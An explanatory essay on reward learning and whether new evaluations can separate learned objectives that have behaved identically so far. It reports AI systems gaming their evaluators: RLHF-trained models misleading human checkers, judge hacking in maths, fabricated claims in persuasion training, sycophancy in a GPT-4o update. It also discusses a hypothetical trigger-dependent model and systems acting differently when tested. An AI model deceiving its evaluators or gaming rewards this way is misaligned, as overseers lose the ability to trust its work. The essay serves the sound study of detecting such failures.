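# Can behaviourally equivalent learned objectives be separated by new evaluations?

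## Learned objectives and the tests applied to them

A learned objective is what a trained AI system actually pursues or scores highly. It can differ from the training objective, the quantity that developers set up training to increase. Developers usually look for a difference with behavioural tests, which give the system inputs and record only what it does. These tests can be inconclusive, because two different objectives may lead to the same behaviour on every input tried so far. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which of several rival hypotheses to believe. They have long disputed whether it lasts, since new evidence may break the tie. For trained systems, the practical question is whether a new evaluation can separate objectives that produced the same behaviour on all earlier ones.

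### Reward functions, policies and reward models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A reward function assigns a number to outcomes or actions, with higher numbers being better. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions or answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and one possible policy is to turn it on whenever the room is below 70°F. Training starts with a policy that switches the heater more or less at random and adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the reward. The training objective is the expected sum of the rewards, in which later rewards may count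 for less.

Developers can learn a reward function from people's judgements when nobody has a formula for what they want, such as a good answer to a medical question or a good backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of this method. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one closer to a backflip. An algorithm looked for the reward function that best explained those choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot on that function. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

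Developers of language models use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learned reward function is a reward model, a network trained to compute a single number from a question and an answer. The policy is the language model, which writes the answers. In the standard set-up Lambert describes, each episode is one question and one answer. Training raises the average reward-model score minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from its starting point.

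### From scores to choices

People who compare answers do not report scores. They say which of two answers they prefer, so a reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to such choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, turns this into

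$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If answer 1 scores 2 points more than answer 2, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, and if it scores 2 points less, the probability is about 0.12. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

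Training the reward model uses the same formula. For each comparison in the data, the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

The figure of 0.88 depends on assumptions as well as scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, the probability depends only on the difference between two numbers, and comparisons are independent, with no effects from individual annotators. It notes that these are often violated in practice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) adds a condition on the annotators. Suppose each annotator has a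 bias $b$ towards or against an answer, and prefers answer 1 whenever $r_1 + b_1$ exceeds $r_2 + b_2$. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution. If the biases varied less, annotators would prefer an answer with the same 2-point lead more than 88% of the time.

Conditions like these are auxiliary assumptions, which are the further claims needed to derive a prediction from an objective. They can be about beliefs, abilities or test conditions.

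### Reading a reward model, inferring a policy's objective

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can run it on any input and read the score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten openly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. (A token is a word or fragment of text that the model handles as one unit.) This came to about 256,000 answers for each Gemma model and about 128,000 for each Llama 3 model. Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty of a public benchmark leaderboard, yet their rankings of the tokens differed starkly, sometimes even between models from the same developer.

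This kind of exhaustive search works only for answers one token long, because the number of possible answers grows too fast with length to score them all. Even testers who have the reward model therefore see its scores only on the inputs they think to try.

A policy gives testers less direct evidence of its objective, because it outputs probabilities of actions in each situation and no score for outcomes. Testers have to infer the objective from the policy's behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning formalises this inference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe it as inverting a model of how the observed agent plans. That model is an auxiliary assumption. For example, when a chess player gives away the queen, the move alone doesn't show whether the player wants to win but plays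 badly or wants to lose and plays well.

The training objective does not determine which goal a system learns either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what the developers want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out wrong afterwards, which can happen even when the training objective is perfect. For example, one game-playing agent was trained to collect a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin usually was.

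Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an even simpler case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent is trained to find doors in mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in every training maze. Only a maze with blue doors, or with red things that are not doors, could show which goal the agent had learned.

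Researchers disagree about what it means to say that a system "has" an objective. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" only for a criterion that the system itself uses when it searches among possible outputs. They stress that a trained system may contain no such search, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without aiming at anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker definition, under which behaviour in a given setting is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. The same behaviour can therefore be consistent with several goals at once.

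In one experiment, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a companion bot always took the right route. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed it anyway and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the reward throughout. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with both "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the bot". The plainer term "learned objective" covers both the stricter and the looser usage, though the stricter one makes a claim about the system's internals that behaviour can support only indirectly.

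### Four reward models that agree so far

In a small example, four reward models score answers to questions, and a grader, either a person or another AI system, judges the answers.

| Model | Scoring rule | Score of the correct answer, which convinces | Score of the wrong answer, which does not | Predicted preference for the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
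| B | 2 if the answer convinces the grader, 0 otherwise | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| C | A's score plus a number $k$ that depends only on the question | $2+k$ | $k$ | 0.88 |
| D | A's score, except on questions that carry a certain mark, where it scores like B | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |

Each test so far has presented a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and recorded only which one was preferred. In every case, the correct answer convinced the grader and the wrong answer did not. No question contained the mark, which could be anything that a question may or may not contain, such as a particular phrase or a date.

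Model C's scores can differ greatly from model A's. If $k$ is 5 for a physics question and −3 for a history question, C scores the two physics answers 7 and 5 and the two history answers −1 and −3. The lead is 2 in both cases, so the prediction is again 0.88. Reward-learning researchers call such a change an invariance, meaning that it leaves a given kind of behaviour unchanged.

The four models can represent four trained networks, or four hypotheses about a single system whose scoring rule nobody can inspect. In either case, the record favours none of them. Each model predicts that the correct answer wins with probability 0.88, so 88 wins in 100 tests would fit all four equally well. Another thousand tests of the same kind would estimate that probability more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish the models. The predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions, including the Bradley–Terry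 formula. Model B requires a further assumption about which answers this grader finds convincing.

### Why the difference matters in use

As long as the correct answers are also the convincing ones, a developer could use model A or model B without noticing a difference. Training a policy against the reward model makes it more likely that convincing answers will be wrong, because training favours whatever scores well. Under model B, a wrong answer that convinces the grader scores as high as a correct one and may be easier to produce. For example, in the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping it.

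*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in language models. In its programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, of which there were 34 on average. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest, roughly what human evaluators tended to check. After training, evaluators with ten minutes per program approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, but the share that were correct barely rose. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. On a reading-comprehension task, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

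Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar comparison with small models, school mathematics problems and a language model as the judge. Training on the judge's verdict raised the share of accepted answers without a detectable gain in accuracy on fresh problems. With one judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded correctness instead, the larger policy gained about 5 points of accuracy, so the choice between a reward like A and a reward like B affected how accurate that policy became. The smaller policy showed no clear gain under either reward.

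*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports on language models rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. These experiments show how a reward like B affects behaviour, but separate tests are needed to establish whether the resulting policies have learned to pursue persuasion as a goal of their own.

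Ordinary evaluations can miss such a shift before release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good, as did a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user even by validating doubts or urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. An evaluation for sycophancy might have exposed the problem earlier, and the company later began adding one.

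In that case it is fairly clear, at least in hindsight, what the missing test should have looked like, but it is less clear for the four reward models, which differ from one another in different ways and have all passed every test so far. Which of these models could a tester separate if free to design any new evaluation?

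## What "behaviourally equivalent" can mean

A tester could separate model B from model A with one new comparison, between a correct answer that does not convince the grader and a wrong answer that does. Model A gives the correct answer a 0.88 chance of winning, and model B gives it 0.12. Model C is harder to separate from A, because the two agree on every pair of answers to the same question. Calling both B and C "behaviourally equivalent" to A hides this difference, so the phrase needs a more exact meaning.

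### Three relations

Two objectives are called "behaviourally equivalent" if they predict the same results, but this can mean the same results for every test already run, for every test of a given kind (including tests nobody has run), or for anything the system could ever do. Agreement on all possible behaviour implies agreement on every kind of behavioural test, and agreement on one kind of test implies agreement on past tests of that kind, but neither implication holds in reverse.

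A definition from Skalse and colleagues' work on invariance covers all of these cases. Let $f$ be a function that maps a reward function $R$ to what an observer sees. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent relative to $f$ if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. Here $f(R)$ can be the list of test results predicted from $R$ and the auxiliary assumptions. Adding tests to the list can split a group of equivalent reward functions but can never merge two groups. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a developer if every reward function in the group implies the same answer to the developer's question, such as which policy is best.

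The table applies this to the four models. Each entry shows whether the model predicts the same results as model A on every test in the set.

| Set of tests | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tests already run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A correct, convincing answer against a wrong, unconvincing one, on any question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any two answers to the same unmarked question | No | Yes | Yes |
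| Any two answers to the same question, marked or unmarked | No | Yes | No |
| Any two answers, even to different questions | No | No | No |

Adding the mark to the old tests would not separate model D from A, because D scores marked questions as B does, and B agrees with A on the old pairs. Separating D from A requires both the mark and a pair of answers in which the correct answer is not the more convincing one.

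Model C differs from A only when a test compares answers to different questions. With the earlier offsets, C scores a wrong physics answer 5 and a correct history answer −1, so it gives the history answer a 0.002 chance of beating the physics answer, while A gives it 0.88. Whether this counts as a difference in possible behaviour depends on the system. A language model that always receives one question and returns one answer never makes such a choice, so C and A agree on everything it could do. A system that could pick which question to answer would favour physics questions under C. If the system is the reward model itself, its scores are its behaviour, and inspecting them distinguishes C from A.

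Model B would agree with A on all possible behaviour only if every correct answer convinced this grader and no wrong answer did.

### Accuracy, rankings, scores and policies

Developers often compare reward models by their accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as how often a reward model ranks two outputs in the same order as the true reward. Equal accuracy is a weak form of agreement. Two reward models that each rank 90 of 100 pairs correctly agree on every pair if they make the same 10 mistakes, but disagree on 20 pairs if their mistakes don't overlap. If their mistakes are statistically independent, they disagree on about 18. In general, two models can disagree on a share of pairs as large as the sum of their error rates.

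*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studies the same problem in models that sort cases into two classes. It defines "discrepancy" as the largest share of predictions on which a baseline model and any almost equally accurate rival disagree. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports a result by Marx, Pin Calmon and Ustun on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, where a rival with 1% less accuracy than the baseline could disagree with it on over 17% of predictions. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats disagreement between good models on a particular case as a possible sign that the case is hard. Someone comparing objectives can also use such cases directly as tests to separate them.

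Two reward functions can rank every pair of outcomes identically and still give different scores. Suppose one scores three outcomes 3, 2 and 0, and another scores them 3, 1 and 0. A tester who records only which outcome ranks higher can't tell the two functions apart. But the Bradley–Terry formula gives the middle outcome a 0.88 chance of beating the worst under the first scores and 0.73 under the second, so recording how often judges choose each outcome could reveal the difference.

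Two reward functions that rank outcomes identically can still lead to different policies. Suppose a system must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. The coin toss is worth 1.5 on average under both reward functions. A system maximising the first function takes the middle outcome, which is worth 2. A system maximising the second takes the coin toss, because the middle outcome is worth only 1.

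Two reward functions can also produce the same policy when they rank states differently. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach any of three states, X, Y and Z. The user prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but the agent has learned a reward that puts X first, Z second and Y last. The agent still goes to X, as the user wants, but if X becomes unreachable, it goes to Z, the worst state for the user.

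Trained language models show a related gap between ranking answers and writing them. *ECHO* (2026) compared 17 training runs on a dataset of human-style preferences. The better a run's model ranked held-out answers, the less often a public reward model scored that model's own answers above the base model's. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, poorly predicted which reward model would train the better language model. One reason is that during training a reward model scores the current policy's answers, which may be quite different from those in the benchmark's pairs.

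### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

One way to compare two reward functions is to train a policy on each and compare how the policies behave. Gleave and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A policy may do badly because training failed, even though the reward was right, or do well in one environment under a reward that would lead to bad behaviour in another. They propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the reward functions directly.

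EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and arriving in a random next state, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The tester chooses the distributions behind these averages. The standard form is

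$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(m(s') - \bar{m}\bigr).$$

The added terms cancel potential shaping, which adds reward for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. Shaping of this kind doesn't change which policies are best. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a "coverage distribution" of transitions, and converts it to the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Positive rescaling and constant shifts don't affect the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

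Each episode has one question and one answer, so there are no later rewards and $\gamma$ can be 0. The standard form is then the answer's score minus the average score of answers to the same question. Model A's scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and −1. Model C's physics scores of 7 and 5 also become 1 and −1, as do its history scores of −1 and −3. The Pearson distance between the raw scores of A and C on these four answers is 0.62, but their EPIC distance is 0.

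Model B's distance from A depends on the coverage. If the coverage includes only correct, convincing answers and wrong, unconvincing ones, the distance is 0. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of correct or wrong and convincing or unconvincing, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. Model D's distance depends on how common the mark is. With the same four combinations and the mark on 1% of questions, the correlation is 0.99 and the distance is only 0.07.

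A small EPIC distance limits how much a developer can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Let $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ be the best policies under $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let $G_1$ be a policy's expected total reward under $R_1$. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_1(\pi_1^*) - G_1(\pi_2^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

Here $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of $R_1$'s scores. $K$ must be large enough that neither best policy makes a transition more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution does. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite $K$ is large enough and the bound gives no guarantee. For example, if the coverage distribution contains no convincing wrong answers, the bound gives no guarantee about a policy that learns to write them.

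Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to illustrate this problem. In a maze where a point must travel round a wall to a goal, Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Measured on data from random movement, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward model learned from preferences. On data from an expert policy, Mirage's distance was 0.00005. Yet a policy trained on Mirage earned a true return of −30.4, against −5.6 for the preference-learned model and −5.2 for the true reward. Mixing expert and random movement raised Mirage's distance to 0.397, because the mixture happened to reach the spot. Model D poses the same difficulty, and its mark may be much harder to reach by chance.

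In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proposed a family of distances between reward functions with stronger guarantees in a known environment. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances are unaffected by potential shaping, positive rescaling, or differences in how a reward function spreads the same expected reward over the possible next states. Two reward functions have distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. This is stricter than requiring them to share a best policy, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

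Suppose a developer moves from one policy to another that $R_2$ rates at least as highly. The worst-case loss under $R_1$, as a share of the gap between $R_1$'s best and worst policies, lies between two positive constant multiples of the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that EPIC lacks this property, since it can give a positive distance to rewards that order all policies identically in every environment.

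STARC is this precise because it depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance could bound the loss from below in every environment. If actions had no effect on what happened next, all policies would earn the same reward under any given reward function, so any two reward functions would be interchangeable. A STARC distance of 0 therefore applies to one environment and may not hold in another.

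Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less exact. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the real distance is 0. The copy's estimate was still closer to the true reward than those of a reward with a second target, a random reward and a reversed reward, so the estimates could rank candidates but could not confirm that two were equivalent.

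Later work has mostly dealt with which transitions a distance should use to compare rewards. EPIC's averages include transitions that cannot happen, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward model gives unreliable scores on these because it never saw them in training. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that relies on transitions closer to physically possible ones. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) adapt the standard form to small samples in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. In their example, a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. They also object that STARC needs estimates of long-run value, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement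 Learning* (2024) uses STARC in the theory of inferring rewards from behaviour.

Researchers also use EPIC to score new reward models. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between reward models that judge images and the true reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found the distance less useful for reward functions that language models wrote for simulated robots. On ten robot-arm tasks, these rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within that range, a smaller distance was not associated with a better benchmark score (rank correlation −0.08).

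This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where lower distance generally went with better policies, but the two sets of experiments covered different distances. In the maze, the good reward models were within about 0.1 of the true reward and the bad ones were beyond 0.4. The robot-arm rewards lay in between, where the bound allows much larger losses than it does within 0.1. The robot-arm benchmark also counted completed tasks rather than reward earned.

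Computing any of these distances requires access to both reward functions. A tester can compare two reward models, or two written hypotheses about a system's objective, but can't measure the distance between a hypothesis and an objective they can only infer from the system's behaviour.

### How much a clean record can show

Two objectives are equivalent on a set of tests if they predict the same result for every test. Finding no difference in a finite number of trials supports only the weaker claim that differences are rare. Suppose a tester gives two reward models 1,000 random pairs of answers, and the models prefer the same answer every time. If they differ on a share $p$ of all such pairs, the chance that they agree on all 1,000 is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is about 0.3%. For $n$ trials without a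 disagreement, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

A rate of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 disagreements in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials with no disagreements. Comparison is harder still when choices are noisy, because a single choice cannot show that two probabilities differ. A model that gave the correct answer a lead of 1.9 points instead of model A's 2 would predict a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.88. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error is about ±2 percentage points, which is too wide to tell the two models apart reliably.

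The 0.3% bound assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the inputs the system will receive in use. Test sets often break this assumption. If 1,000 questions are really 50 questions with 20 rewordings each, and the rewording does not affect the models' behaviour, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound rises to about 6%. If a developer picked the questions by hand, the bound does not apply to the questions users ask.

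The assumption can also hold during testing and fail later. Training a policy against a reward model can make rare disagreements common. A user who searches for inputs on which the models differ is not drawing them at random, and a system may behave differently when cues reveal that it is being tested. Model D's mark could also be a future date. No question drawn from today's use would then contain it, so even 3 million clean trials would put no limit on how often D will differ from A after that date.

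## Reward functions that give the same behaviour, and what a second environment changes

Running more trials can uncover a rare disagreement between two reward models, but it can't separate model C from model A on answers to the same question, because they make identical predictions there. Researchers have worked out which changes to a reward function can't be detected in this way. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, and next-state redistribution moves it between the possible results of a single action. Either change can become detectable when the system acts in a different environment.

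### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which the EPIC distance cancels out, assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ then becomes

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are best. To see why, take a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. A reward at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, so the added terms come to

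$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last state's term also vanishes, because a terminal state must have a potential of 0 and, on a path that never ends, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to 0. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every path from a given starting state, so the order of the paths doesn't change.

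For example, suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot with one parcel. It can deliver the parcel immediately and finish, or first collect more parcels from a warehouse and then deliver them all. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the potentials be 2 for the depot, 10 for the warehouse and 0 for the finish.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depot to finish | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
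| Depot to warehouse | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Warehouse to finish | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −2 |

The direct route earns 5 under the original reward and 3 under the shaped one. The warehouse route earns 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 under the original reward and 7 + 0.9 × (−2) = 5.2 under the shaped one. Shaping lowers both totals by 2, the potential of the depot, so the warehouse route stays 2.2 points ahead. Taken individually, though, the shaped rewards seem to describe a very different robot, one that likes visiting warehouses and dislikes making deliveries.

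Shaping doesn't affect imperfect choices either. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward available after that action and $\beta$ sets how reliably the policy picks the better action. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions, this is the same logistic formula that links scores to preferences. The warehouse route's $Q$ is 2.2 higher under both reward functions, so the policy takes that route with probability 0.90 under either one.

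Model C is a shaped version of model A. The question is the starting state and the answer ends the episode. If each question has a potential of $-k$ and the end has a potential of 0, shaping adds $\gamma \times 0 - (-k) = k$ to the score of every answer, which is exactly how C differs from A. This holds only if the system does not choose its question. If it first picked a question from a menu, shaping would also subtract $\gamma k$ from the reward for picking that question. Model C does not include that deduction, so with a menu it would not be a shaped version of A.

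### Next-state redistribution

Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for reaching the first state and 2 for reaching the second, and another gives 1 for reaching either. Both give 1 on average, so a system that maximises expected reward values the action equally under both. Skalse and colleagues call any change to the reward function that preserves these averages an S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Such a change can also alter the rewards for impossible transitions in any way, since these don't affect the average.

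In a new environment, the same action might lead to the first state with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. The first reward function then gives an average reward of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while the second still gives 1. To separate the two functions, the tester needs an alternative action with a reward between 0.2 and 1. If a safe action gives 0.5, a system that maximises reward takes the risky action under both functions in the old environment. In the new environment, it switches to the safe action under the first function only. A Boltzmann-rational system with $\beta = 1$ takes the risky action with probability 0.62 in the old environment under either function. In the new environment, the probability falls to 0.43 under the first function and stays at 0.62 under the second.

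The tester could also stay in the old environment and collect a different kind of data, by asking a judge to compare the two results directly. The judge would prefer the second state with probability 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.5 under the second.

Without either step, a learned reward can fail badly when a developer reuses it. Skalse and colleagues consider a reward learned from data that cannot reveal redistribution. They prove that, wherever the odds differ in the new environment, reward functions that fit the old data perfectly can have any average under the new odds. In the two-state example, rewards of 124.75 and −122.75 average 1 at the old odds and 100 at the new ones, while rewards of −125.25 and 127.25 average 1 at the old odds and −100 at the new ones.

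These examples need very large rewards, and the theorem sets no limit on their size. If the tester knew that both rewards lay between 0 and 2, the new average would lie between 0.2 and 1.8. If the probabilities had moved only to 0.51 and 0.49, it would lie between 0.98 and 1.02. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but a tester who can bound the rewards can still rely on them after a small change of environment.

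### How far each kind of data fixes the reward

Skalse and colleagues also work out what would remain ambiguous if a tester had unlimited data of a given kind from one known environment.

| What the tester observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for unreachable transitions |
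| Preferences between lotteries over complete episodes | As in the row above, plus positive rescaling |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | All potential shaping; next-state redistribution |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |

An optimal policy reveals the least about the reward function, because it shows only which action is best and not by how much. If direct delivery paid 1 instead of 5, an optimal robot would still take the warehouse route. A Boltzmann-rational robot would take it with probability 0.998 instead of 0.90, so the frequency of its mistakes gives information about the size of the rewards. Noise in comparisons helps for the same reason, but only if the tester knows its exact form. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on this knowledge and on unlimited data.

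Recordings of a system's behaviour can give less information than its full policy. A Boltzmann-rational system tries every action, so recordings eventually show its policy in every state it can reach. An optimal system may never visit some of the states it could reach, so recordings only loosely constrain the rewards there.

The result for complete episodes implies that comparing episodes with different starting states rules out any potential that varies across those states. Model C's potential of $-k$ varies from question to question, so it has gone undetected only because the tests so far have never compared answers to different questions.

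Two kinds of data can each reveal differences between reward functions that the other misses. For example, a table of the total rewards expected after each action in each state would reveal shaping but not redistribution, while the total rewards of complete episodes would reveal redistribution but not all shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if neither reveals everything that the other does. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, which is a reason to look at several environments.

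Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if a developer only wants an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. The main exception is the ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons, which don't determine the best option in choices such as the earlier coin toss.

### Observing one objective in two environments

Economists have a similar reason to want the reward function itself. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict the tax's effect, an economist needs to know investors' preferences and not just how they trade today, because they will trade differently once the tax applies.

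Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask when behaviour in two environments is enough to recover such preferences. They study an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with weight $\lambda$. It takes every action with some positive probability. If the tester observes the policy $\pi$ and knows the transition probabilities $T$, the reward must have the form

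$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $v(s)$ is the total value the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The policy does not constrain $v$, so any choice of it gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. In an environment with 18 states and 5 actions, for example, the reward consists of 90 numbers. The policy gives only 72 independent values, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so one number per state remains free.

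A second environment with the same reward gives a second equation for each state and action. The tester now has 90 equations and 36 unknowns, 18 for each environment. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. Cao and colleagues prove that everything else follows if the two environments, or the two discount factors, are different enough. Their condition is hard to check directly, and Rolland and colleagues give an equivalent one. For $n$ states and $m$ actions, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when

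$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1,$$

where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The rank counts how many of the equations are independent. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, it was 35 every time, as required. The reward was also recoverable in a grid of 100 cells, either from two agents whose moves went astray at different rates or from two agents with different discount factors.

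In the delivery robot example, a second discount factor separates the two rewards. The potentials were chosen to cancel at $\gamma = 0.9$, and they no longer cancel at $\gamma = 0.5$. Under the original reward, the warehouse route is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the direct route 5, so the robot goes to the warehouse with probability 0.27. Under the shaped reward, the warehouse route is worth 7 + 0.5 × (−2) = 6 and the direct route 3, so the robot goes to the warehouse with probability 0.95.

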